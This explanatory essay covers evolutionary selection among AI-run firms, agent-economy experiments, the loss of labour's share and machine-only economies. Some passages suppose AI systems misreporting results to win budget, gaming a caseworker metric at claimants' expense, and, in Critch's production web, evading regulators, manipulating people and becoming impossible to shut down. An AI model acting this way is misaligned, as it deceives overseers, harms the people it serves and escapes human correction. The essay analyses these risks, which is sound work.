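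AI may also make firms larger. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that the usual limits on a firm's size, such as slow communication and employees' dislike of work, come from human nature and need not apply to AI. They cite a model in which falling costs of organisation cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. With so few firms, bankruptcy would cause very little selection, and any selection that remained would mostly take place inside firms.

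Selection also needs units that differ, and another of Patel's proposals would remove those differences. He expects a central model to absorb everything its copies learn and then send out new specialised copies, so that the company works much more like a single mind. If every sales unit receives the same update overnight, the firm has no better or worse ones to choose between. A firm may still want to keep several versions, because identical copies make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

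### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose a firm has many AI-run sales units and divides its budget among them again in every round. One variant starts with a thousandth of the budget and gains 1% per round relative to the others. The ratio of its budget to everyone else's is 1 to 999 at first and grows by a factor of 1.01 each round. The variant reaches half of the budget after t rounds, where

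**1.01^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694**

This takes seven centuries at one round a year, roughly the pace of an annual budget, but less than two years at one round a day.

| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half of the budget | One round a year | One round a day | One round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,910 | 6,910 years | 19 years | 9.5 months |
| 1% | 694 | 694 years | 1.9 years | 29 days |
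| 5% | 142 | 142 years | 4.7 months | 6 days |
| 20% | 38 | 38 years | 38 days | 1.6 days |

The change is easy to miss at first, because with a 1% advantage the variant still has less than 1% of the budget after a third of the 694 rounds.

The calculation assumes that the firm rewards the advantage reliably, but a 1% difference is hard to see in a day's results. If one unit's daily sales typically vary by 20% around their average, the firm needs about 3,200 days of results from each variant before it can distinguish a 1% gap from chance. A thousand copies of each variant would produce those results in just over three days. A variant with only one copy is more likely to disappear through bad luck. By the rule of thumb behind Yudkowsky's figures for genes, it would have about a 2% chance of ever taking over.

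Slow results are a harder problem. A firm has to wait to learn whether a client will renew an annual contract or whether a new machine will last ten years, but each day it can count the calls a unit answered, the orders it took or the complaints it closed. A firm that wants daily rounds of selection therefore has to use measures like these as proxies for eventual profit, and they can be wrong.

### A fast test inside a slow one

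Branwen's essay is mainly about this problem. A bankruptcy provides very little information, as in Yudkowsky's count of bits, and nobody can tell from it whether the accountant, the location or a war abroad ruined the company. Companies therefore rely on forecasts, targets and planning software, which give quick feedback and can link a result to a particular decision. But these can be systematically wrong, and a company eventually fails if they lead it too far from what earns money.

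Branwen calls the quick internal measure the inner loss and the slow external one the outer loss. (In machine learning, a loss is a score that training tries to reduce.) In one of the essay's examples, DeepMind trained 30 AI agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned from points for events such as taking a flag, because learning from victories alone would have been far too slow. But an agent can collect many such points while its team loses, so a second, slower process compared agents by the matches they won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. This process also adjusted how much each kind of point counted for each agent.

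In an AI-run firm, the inner selection process would be daily competition for budget, and the outer one would be whether the firm stays solvent. A firm with enough cash to survive ten years of losses could run 3,650 daily rounds before going bankrupt. A variant with a 1% advantage per round needs only 694 rounds to grow from a thousandth of the budget to half. If that variant does well on the internal measure but loses customers, it could spread through the whole firm before the losses become dangerous.

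Bankruptcies would also have difficulty removing a harmful variant from an industry as fast as it spreads within firms. An internal advantage of 1% a day multiplies a variant's odds by about 38 in a year. If half of the firms using it closed every year, the number of copies would only roughly halve. Managers could act faster by noticing the damage and deleting the variant everywhere, but the correction would then come from their judgement rather than from the market.

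Branwen asks what happens if the outer test disappears, and points to the Soviet Union as an example of a whole economy without one. The test can also weaken. If bankruptcy depends more on accidents or government decisions and less on what buyers want, the covariance between a firm's traits and its survival shrinks, and firms become less efficient. A test can also fail because the people subject to it can switch it off, as a medical example in the essay shows. The physician Paul Brand developed gloves and socks that warned patients who had lost their sense of pain, to leprosy or other conditions, when they were about to injure themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team added electric shocks, the patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. A firm that can get a rescue whenever it makes losses can avoid the test in a similar way.

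The outer test, bankruptcy, could remain just as strong if people lost their purchasing power. A firm that sells only to other firms still fails if they stop buying, so bankruptcy would keep correcting its plans, but towards whatever those firms pay for. Branwen describes the outer test as a ground truth. It shows whether a firm can pay its bills, which is evidence about human welfare only as long as people's spending pays many of those bills.

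The test is not very strict even now, since few listed companies end in bankruptcy. Branwen says it maintains a baseline or produces a modest improvement at best. Large companies can take decades to fail, and Branwen's example is the retailer Sears.

### Who decides which units grow?

Inside an AI-run firm, a unit's fitness is how fast its money, computing power and number of copies grow compared with other units'. Patel leaves open how the firm would decide which units grow. The board might plan everything centrally and spend $10 billion simulating different one-year plans. Or the firm might "run some kind of evolutionary process on different departments", giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. In either case, he expects profits and losses to remain the final test.

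Companies run by people already have a version of this internal competition. *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991) uses a field study of the chip maker Intel to examine how selection inside a company combines with selection from outside. *Intel Corporation's Internal Ecology of Strategy Making (Abridged)* (Burgelman and Christensen, 2015) follows the company from early memory chips to microprocessors, as it entered and left business lines that competed for resources. In research of this kind, top managers matter less for devising each strategy than for designing the rules by which projects win or lose support. Intel had only a few such business lines, and each contest between them took years.

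In the interview, Branwen expected firms to automate from the bottom up and to keep a human chief executive for some time. The AI systems would bring proposals, and the executive would accept or reject them. These firms might beat fully automated ones, because the AI systems would be too short-sighted to carry out a new long-term strategy. Selection inside such a firm would resemble plant breeding, in which the breeder's taste sets the direction. But one person can't compare thousands of units every day, so the executive would soon have to rely on summary figures or let another AI system choose.

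Those figures would come largely from inside the firm. Patel expects automation to worsen the old problem of managers knowing more than owners, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the company and outside shareholders almost nothing. A sales unit could win its extra 1% of the budget by serving customers better, by booking revenue early, or by writing reports that the allocating system tends to accept, and the number of rounds would be 694 in each case.

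If some variants happen to describe their results a little more favourably than others, and the organisation allocates budgets based on those descriptions, favourable descriptions will spread even if no variant aims to mislead anyone.

### Promotion and public budgets

Science is a well-studied example of selection by an internal measure. Universities often hire and promote researchers partly according to how much they publish. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that this is enough to spread poor methods, even if no scientist cheats or notices what is happening. Small studies and loose analysis produce publishable findings, including false ones, with less effort. A laboratory that works this way publishes more, so its members get more of the available jobs and teach their own students the same methods.

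Smaldino and McElreath support the argument with a computer model and 60 years of data on statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Power in the behavioural sciences didn't improve over this period, although critics kept pointing out that it was too low. That fits the model but doesn't prove it, since the expense of large studies could also have kept power low. Another team rebuilt the model independently in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, which describes individual laboratories as the unit of selection. The model is therefore about groups that share methods and pass them on, much like business units.

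According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), the process needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a way to get through it by raising numbers without doing better work. Many companies meet both conditions when they promote managers who hit quarterly targets. But promotion has only a weak effect on heredity among human managers. A promoted manager leaves the old job to someone else, who may do it quite differently, and influences the new department mainly by example and by choosing staff. Managers are also promoted only a few times in a career.

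If an AI manager hits its targets, the firm can leave it in place and install copies of it in every other department, so promotion becomes a form of reproduction. The firm could do this every week, and the copies would inherit whatever habits helped the original hit its targets, including any that nobody had looked for.

Selection could also take hold in public bodies, because many have budgets but no customers who can take their money elsewhere. In a hypothetical employment office, AI caseworkers handle all the claims, and each week the ministry gives more cases to the versions that close the most. One version closes difficult cases early by referring people to unsuitable jobs, which gives it a 5% advantage per week. If it starts with a thousandth of the cases, it will handle half of them after 142 weeks, or less than three years. Voters, courts and auditors can correct the office, but elections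 may come only every four or five years, and voters then judge the whole government at once.

The people who use this office never had any purchasing power over it, so losing their wages would not remove a check on it. The risk comes from combining exact copying with a poor measure, and an office could face it while most people still had jobs. Changing the measure, or how closely funding follows it, can reduce this risk. The 2019 study of scientific funding found that modified lotteries for grants can slow the spread of bad methods. A purely random draw would remove the link between the measure and the money, but it would also stop rewarding good work.

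### An experiment with agents that earn, die and reproduce

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial economy that has most of the features described so far. Its members are AI agents that earn money, go bankrupt and leave altered copies of themselves. All run on the same language model, which does not change during an experiment. Each agent consists of two prompts (written instructions to the model), a fixed bid and some wealth. One prompt specifies when the agent should step in, and the other what it should do.

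The agents work on a task in steps. At each step, those whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. If the answer is correct, the planner pays 2 and receives 5, the solver pays 5 and receives 8, and the checker pays 8 and receives 10. They make profits of 3, 3 and 2. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still make a profit. After several failures the checker goes bankrupt. If no other agent will then pay 8 to take over from the solver, the solver's income falls too. Rewards and losses at the end of the chain thus gradually reach the agents at the beginning, without anyone having to judge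 each step.

Agents also pay rent periodically, so one that never acts eventually runs out of money. The system deletes agents with negative wealth and adds new ones, either by making small changes to the richest agent's prompts or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct what went wrong. Each new agent bids slightly more than its best rival the first time it is eligible, which guarantees it one trial, and then keeps that bid permanently. Agents that bid more than their work brings in go bankrupt. Those that bid less make a profit until a copy with a slightly higher bid replaces them, so the surviving bids approach the value of the work.

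Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. In most, they restricted each agent, for instance to short answers or a single tool, and compared the population with single agents that had no such limits.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B model (higher is better) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
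| Research on company filings (higher is better) | 60.0% in the main run | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Open-ended scientific research (higher is better) | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best for agents that improve by sharing experience |
| Chip design, energy used multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent, 80.2 for a specialised method without a language model |
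| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | $673 on average, $657 at best | $930 for a single evolving coding agent |

The populations improved a great deal from their starting point, which in mathematics was a score of 15.9% for the restricted agents. The comparisons with single agents are less clear. The abstract's claim that the populations outperform them in mathematics rests on the best run, and the average run did worse than one unrestricted agent. In the test on company filings, the lead over the debating agents amounts to only two questions out of 20. The data-transfer result is stronger, because the population needed 30 rounds and its competitor used 300.

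Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the company filings, the full version averaged 52.5% over several runs. Without the auction it averaged 48.0%, without copies of rich agents 33.5%, and without rewritten versions of failed agents 26.0%. Reproduction therefore contributed more than the market for turns did. But much of the new variation was deliberate, because a language model read about the failures and tried to fix them. Biological mutation isn't directed in this way, and the experiment doesn't show how well blind changes would have worked.

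The prompts evolved towards careful work. In the science tasks, one agent's job was to carry out the next piece of a derivation, and its descendants took part in nine of the eleven successful attempts. The agent's original prompt gave four general instructions. After five generations, the prompt had eight specific ones, such as checking that there are enough equations for the unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original problem. These habits carried over from physics to chemistry and biology. Qi and colleagues don't claim that any particular line caused any particular success.

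As this agent learned to check its own work, the population often needed fewer turns. An early success took ten turns and used all five roles. A later one took three turns, although 14 agents were available. In the data-transfer task, the agents learned to run checks that used few resources before taking actions that used many. The one that requested official evaluations, for example, learned to test the code first and to ask for a score only when it had a reason to expect an improvement.

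In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, selection favoured specialists over a generalist. They added one agent with access to every tool to a population of agents working on company filings, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while two lines of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled with cautious advice for every situation, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about common mistakes in their own work.

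The experimenters set the reward according to the quality of the answer or design. Payments between agents cancel out, so apart from newcomers' starting wealth, the population's only income came from people who wanted good solutions. The reward at the end of each chain played the role of a human buyer at the end of a supply chain. If the experimenters had rewarded long answers instead, the same rules would presumably have bred agents that write long answers. *Economy of Minds* therefore gives good evidence that a population of AI agents can inherit and accumulate useful habits within a few dozen rounds, but almost no evidence about which habits would accumulate if people stopped setting the reward.

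Its mathematical appendix considers agents that try to exploit the system. A single agent that always bids more than it earns will go bankrupt, but a group of cooperating agents can survive if the group as a whole takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. Such a group may even become a monopoly. Selection then acts on the group, and individual members can make losses as long as the others support them.

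Jaraiz (2026), in *The Free-Market Algorithm*, tried to do without a reward set by the experimenter. In the simulation, agents combine goods into new ones, trade with their neighbours, open firms to meet unmet demand, and close firms that can't sell. Recipes stay available once an agent has discovered them, which provides heredity. Jaraiz describes fitness as emerging from the market, but the programmer still set the buyers' preferences, through a rule that makes agents prefer the most complex goods they know of. With this rule, some complex goods became more common than simpler ones. When agents ignored complexity, goods became steadily rarer the more complex they were.

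## Can an economy keep running when people have no money to spend?

The researchers decided what agents would earn money for in the simulated markets of Qi and colleagues and of Jaraiz, but households decide much of this in a real economy. If their wages dwindled, firms might run out of customers before any new kind of selection could begin.

### How labour's share could vanish while wages hold up

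*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Growth doesn't require more of the remaining work, called supplementary, such as live performance or hospitality. As computing power expands, computers come to do every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

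From then on, a worker earns what it would cost to replace them with computers, or less. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

**output = A × (Q + H)**

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H. They stay the same however large Q becomes, and nobody's pay falls. Labour's share of output is H / (Q + H), which is 50% when Q equals H, 10% when Q is nine times H, and 1% when Q is 99 times H.

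Computers are still a long way from that point on Restrepo's figures. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity in early 2023 at about 10²¹ calculations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all those computers together would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. But Restrepo also cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴, at which labour's share would be far below a trillionth.

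Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn the old wages there. This argument requires that human skill and computing power be the only scarce resources. The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid automated firms for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both, and adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

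The transition may also be abrupt. If a shortage of computing power slows automation, wages change gradually. But if computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each task, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when their last remaining task is automated.

US data so far show a much smaller shift. Labour's share of nonfarm business output was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026), compared with 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The labour share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6% over the latest year, which means the share itself fell by a little under one percentage point. The Tribune reports that hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation over the same year, while productivity rose by 2.1%. This matches, on a small scale, Restrepo's pattern of rising pay and a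 falling labour share.

AI need not be the cause of the fall in labour's share. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent factor. Haver Analytics, a data company, also objects that the bureau divides workers' pay by output that includes customs duties. These go to the government, not to workers or owners, so a surge in duties makes labour's share look smaller. Haver removes such taxes in its own series, which runs to the first quarter of 2026, and concludes that a large fall driven by AI "hasn't happened yet".

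### Who would buy the output?

The usual objection to an economy without human spending is that firms would have nobody to sell to. Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' equipment, and spend everything they earn. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When a machine takes over the fishing, the workers all move to coconuts, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. When another machine takes over the coconuts, the workers have no other work and no income. The owners still buy 200 items a day, and machines that could supply 10,000 stand idle.

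Imas then turns the story into a model. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. If labour gets 60% of income, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a fixed total of 38, whatever their income. Every dollar spent becomes somebody's income, and 62 cents of that income is spent again in each round, so output settles at 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. If AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%, the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

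This result depends mostly on the assumption that people already have all they want. If the fixed part of spending had doubled, output would have held steady even with labour's share at 5%. With the fixed part at 40, output falls once labour's share drops below about 57%. The measured US share has dropped from 63.9% to 53.0% since 2000, yet the economy has grown. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the model leaves out something large.

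Imas notes that nobody in this version of the model invests. When owners save, their money can pay for new machines, which gives the firms that make machines customers. A second version includes investment, which makes up 15% of output before AI and would have to rise above 50% to keep output at 100 afterwards. If interest rates can't fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, output drops to about 37.

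In "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas also describes, the economy declines more slowly. People work when young and live on their savings when old, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. When software becomes more durable, programmers prosper at first. Later, the stock of old code competes with them and their pay drops, so many move into personal services, where wages fall too. Young people then save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines to work with. With a saving rate of 0.2, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the stock of machines shrinks by 65%. With a saving rate of 0.85, people end up permanently better off.

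An economy is unlikely to suffer from both of these mechanisms at once, because in Imas's model the rich save more than firms are willing to invest, while in "Robots Are Us" people save too little. Imas doubts that either would shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow its growth. Imas's reasons are that rich people have always found new things to want, automation would probably be gradual, and governments would respond before output fell far.

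A reader of the essay raised another objection: somebody has to make the coconut harvesters, so people would still earn wages doing that. Those wages would also disappear if machines made the harvesters, but the harvester factory would still buy steel, energy and machines of its own. The island example leaves out this trade between firms, which is the only kind of trade in a model from the 1930s.

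### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. In his model, each industry uses up some goods and produces others one period later. The food and housing that workers need count as inputs, like fuel, and nobody consumes anything more.

Take a hypothetical economy that makes only machines and energy. Making a machine uses up 0.2 machines and 0.3 units of energy. Making a unit of energy uses up 0.5 machines and 0.1 units of energy. If the economy starts with 100 machines and 68.1 units of energy, it can produce 185 machines and 126 units of energy by the next period:

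| | Machines used up | Energy used up |
|---|---|---|
| Making 185 machines | 37 | 55.5 |
| Making 126 units of energy | 63 | 12.6 |
| Total | 100 | 68.1 |

Both stocks have grown by 85% and are in the same proportion as before, so the economy can do the same again in every later period. To find this rate, let m and e be the stocks of machines and energy, and g the factor by which both grow. The stocks have to cover what the next, larger round of production uses up:

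**m = g × (0.2m + 0.5e)**
**e = g × (0.3m + 0.1e)**

If we write k for 1/g and eliminate m and e, we get (k − 0.2)(k − 0.1) = 0.15. The positive solution is k ≈ 0.54, so g ≈ 1.85, which is the fastest growth the two recipes allow. An economy with a different mix of machines and energy has to change its mix before it can keep growing this fast.

This is a closed machine economy, in which firms have only other firms as customers and reinvest all their output. Of the 185 machines, energy producers take 117 for the next round and machine makers take the other 68. If a machine sells for 1 and a unit of energy for 1.135, a machine costs 0.54 to make and a unit of energy about 0.61. Both industries then make a profit of 85% on their costs and spend all of it on expanding.

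Demand can still fail, but for a different reason than on the island. If the firms decided to expand by only 50% next time, they would need 150 machines, and 35 of the 185 would go unsold. The machine makers might then order less energy, and a slump could spread without involving households. Von Neumann's model doesn't explain why firms would reinvest everything, as it assumes they do, but it shows that growth doesn't require sales to people. It also removes the link between workers' savings and investment on which "Robots Are Us" depends, because firms reinvest their own profits.

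By the same arithmetic, supporting people slows growth. Suppose that making a machine also takes a human worker, whose food and housing use another 0.1 units of energy. The fastest possible growth then falls from 85% to 67% per period, and rises again if firms can replace the worker with something that uses less than 0.1 units. People who own firms but don't work also slow growth when they consume. If they take 20% of each period's output, growth falls from 85% to 48%, and if they take 46%, the economy stops growing.

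### How fast a real machine economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, last revised in May 2026, does this calculation for 398 US industries instead of two. It uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and adds how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. It assumes that AI can do all human work, technology otherwise stays as it is, and there is no foreign trade. In this scenario, robots with bodies costing $30,000 do the physical work, and one server does the thinking of more than a hundred workers.

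The table shows the fastest annual growth rates as the essay adds one complication after another. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59 means the economy doubles every 1.2 years.

| Complication added | Factories used as now | Round-the-clock shifts, normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
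| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the economy doubles in about three years. The US economy, which typically grows 2 to 3% a year, takes about 23 to 35 years to double.

In such an economy, construction would grow from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, because these industries supply what every other industry needs in order to expand. According to the essay, this shift between industries alone would probably take several years.

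Energy is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. The third row of the table allows for this by doubling the equipment that mining and drilling require. But with power entirely from solar panels and batteries, the essay's rate with round-the-clock shifts is only 0.45, and with nuclear power it is 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, and neither includes construction delays. Robots and computing that cost ten times as much would cut the rate in the second row from 0.79 to 0.46. The method also assumes that every industry can expand at the same pace, so one input that is slow to expand, such as advanced chips, could hold back all the rest for years.

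These doubts concern how fast a machine economy could grow and have little bearing on whether it could exist. The last row of the table is more relevant to people's purchasing power. It uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. In that model, people consume about half of what firms could otherwise have invested, yet the economy still doubles every one to three years. People can therefore spend a great deal without preventing rapid growth, provided they have a claim on the output.

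### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagines how such an economy might come about. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries power the car a mother drives to her child's football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each change is profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same happens everywhere, the economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody.

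Alexander reduces the idea to two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They keep trading with each other even if no one else wants either product. The example works like the machine-and-energy economy, but with different goods.

Alexander then argues against the scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other companies to sell to. Later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some human want at the end of its chain. A rich person could pay for a loop of firms that serves no one, but has no obvious reason to. The remaining possibility is an accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Small mismatches could also add up. If a mining company is a hundred steps away from the nearest household,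 and the company at each step slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something that no household would pay for.

But such loops already exist within an economy that also sells to households. Steelworks buy machinery made of steel, and power stations run on equipment made with electricity from other power stations. Household spending could therefore shrink while these loops remained. It is harder to say whether firms would keep investing as that spending fell.

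One of the first readers to reply to Alexander doubted that things would get that far. The reader argued that even if automation made nearly all of the then seven billion consumers obsolete, a few million extremely rich owners would remain. The economy could move away from human wants only as fast as people put AI systems in charge, which would leave time to choose something else. This is a good argument against a sudden and complete break, but a weaker one for thinking that most people would keep their influence, since it concedes that only the rich would.

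### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch offers a reason why firms might move in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. In his story, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software for advising managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other and with robotic manufacturers, until together they need nothing from any company outside the group. Critch calls this group the production web.

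People do well at first. Goods are very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies switch to digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air until people can't survive.

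Critch retells the story with different details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce more drives them all. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company or one AI system might not be enough, since others would take over its role.

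Much of this is sorting, but successful habits could also spread by copying, because the companies run variants of the same software, which developers tuned to business practices that worked. In the story, people can still afford what they need for a long time, so this is not a simple loss of purchasing power. Their money loses its influence because the companies stop needing it.

Readers disagreed about how much the story proves. One reviewer on the forum where Critch published it has had every student they mentored in the field read it, but thinks it exaggerates how efficient companies are. The reviewer objects that the story assumes much of the economy always adopts the most efficient change, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The evidence on how slowly companies fail today supports this criticism. Such inefficiency could delay the production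 web by decades, but it gives less reason to think competition would stop pushing towards one.

Another reviewer thought the story was a distraction, because the biggest dangers come from what AI systems themselves are trying to do. If that reviewer is right, reliably obedient AI would remove most of the danger, but if Critch is right, obedient systems working for competing firms could still produce much the same outcome.

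### Who would want to run such an economy?

Von Neumann's model and the US figures make a machine economy look technically possible, given AI that can do all the work, but they don't account for motives. Most economists would add that people invest in order to consume later, so a steelworks that supplies other steelworks still serves somebody's future wants. This holds as long as people own the steelworks and eventually spend the proceeds.

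Rivalry is one reason consumption might never come. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that fears its neighbour might therefore keep postponing consumption, and companies fighting for market share face similar pressure. Some of this production would still have a final customer, since the government would presumably want weapons, but households would have little say in what it ordered.

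Companies may also keep reinvesting out of habit. Their owners may have set up software to reinvest when that was profitable, and may now find it too expensive to supervise. An economy without consumers could then continue even if nobody wanted it, as long as nobody with the power to change the reinvestment rule did so. This leaves open whether human shareholders could still take their money out.

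A completely closed economy would require every firm to stop selling to people, which seems unlikely while billions of people own anything. A partly closed one is easier to imagine. If people receive a tenth of the output in the machine-and-energy example and firms reinvest the rest, growth falls from 85% to about 67% per period, and household demand never disappears. If that tenth keeps people well off, the result is relative disempowerment.

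### AI systems as customers

All of these models treat people as the only consumers. A reader of Alexander's essay imagined a program running an Amazon warehouse that would create demand for more robots, batteries and oil. Economists would call these purchases inputs, because they help deliver parcels that people ordered. But if an AI system controlled money and had aims of its own, or aims that somebody had permanently given it, its spending would look much more like consumption.

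Alexander imagines a wealthy philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. The charity might buy computing power, pay for electricity and commission new data centres for as long as it had money. This would require no rebellion by machines, because the charity would be doing what its founder asked. Alexander expects such bodies to have influence in proportion to their wealth, perhaps 0.1% of the economy, with human preferences guiding the rest. That figure is an illustration, and the share would rise if the charity's wealth grew faster than everyone else's.

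Customers of this kind would weaken Imas's argument about demand. An owner may be satisfied with ten fish a day, but a charity that pays for mathematics has no obvious point at which it would have enough. Output could therefore stay high with hardly any human spending.

The line between inputs and consumption isn't always clear. Von Neumann counted workers' food as an input, although the workers presumably saw it as the purpose of their work. The electricity that runs an AI system is an input if the system is a tool, and arguably consumption if the system's existence matters for its own sake. Relabelling the electricity would change the official GDP figure but not which power stations get built, because that depends on who places the orders.

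The label does matter when judging Alexander's view that such an economy would be pointless. The economist Robin Hanson had described a future economy run by "ems", computer simulations of human brains that spend most of their time working. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander seemed to value creatures only to the extent that they have leisure and wish to do something other than work. If AI systems had experiences that mattered, an economy that served them would be worth something. Hanson's reply doesn't apply to the steel and the mining robots, which have no experiences.

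AI systems could also shape what people want to spend money on. In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated organisations give away houses, cars and yachts to head off regulation. They also run news sites that portray them favourably, so people still choose what to buy, but partly on the basis of what the sellers have told them.

A data centre working for the mathematics charity would still have to satisfy its customer, by delivering more proofs per dollar. It would have no commercial reason to leave farmland or drinking water for the people nearby unless someone made it pay for the land and water it used.

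## Would human owners keep their share against firms that reinvest everything?

People who lose their wages could live on dividends if they own shares in profitable automated firms. Households could then continue to decide much of what firms make.

Most households own too little capital to preserve their purchasing power through ownership. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that of the public shares American households own, the wealthiest 1% of households hold 54%, the next 9% hold 39%, and the bottom half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is real estate, and ordinary houses don't help produce chips, robots or energy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a case in which automation raises productivity and total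 consumption, but households with few skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without it.

Large shareholders would start from a much stronger position, but competition between firms might weaken it too, even if nobody broke the law or took anything from them.

### Pueyo's argument from retained earnings

The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines an economy with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and with almost no limits on markets. The AI systems have the goals their programmers intended, so the trouble doesn't come from a rebellion or a programming mistake. It comes from the way firms grow. Firms pay for expansion mainly out of retained earnings, so those that retain more come to make up more of the economy. Pueyo writes the retained earnings of all firms together as

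**retained earnings = F − wL − iK − δK − T**

Here F is output, L is labour, and w is the wage. K is capital, including intelligent machines. Firms pay dividends and interest to households at rate i, capital wears out at rate δ, and T is net taxes. Payments from one firm to another cancel out.

Two hypothetical firms each have capital of 100 and annual output of 40. Each pays 10 in wages and 5 in taxes, and loses 5 to wear, which leaves 20. The first pays 10 to its owners and reinvests 10, so it grows by 10% a year. The second pays its owners nothing and reinvests all 20, so it grows by 20% a year. At these rates, the second is almost nine times as large as the first after 25 years.

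Selection for growth favours firms that cut any payment that leaves them less to reinvest, including wages. Firms that need fewer workers save on wages, though Pueyo doesn't assume that human labour would vanish. People might stay competitive because intelligent machines may depend on scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles. Selection would then favour firms that paid people less. Pueyo cites evidence that advertising leads people to work longer hours for lower wages, and AI already helps to target advertising. In the extreme case, people would be addicted to both consumption and work, and would earn just enough to survive and keep working. Senior managers would also be at risk, because AI would take over the jobs that need the most thought.

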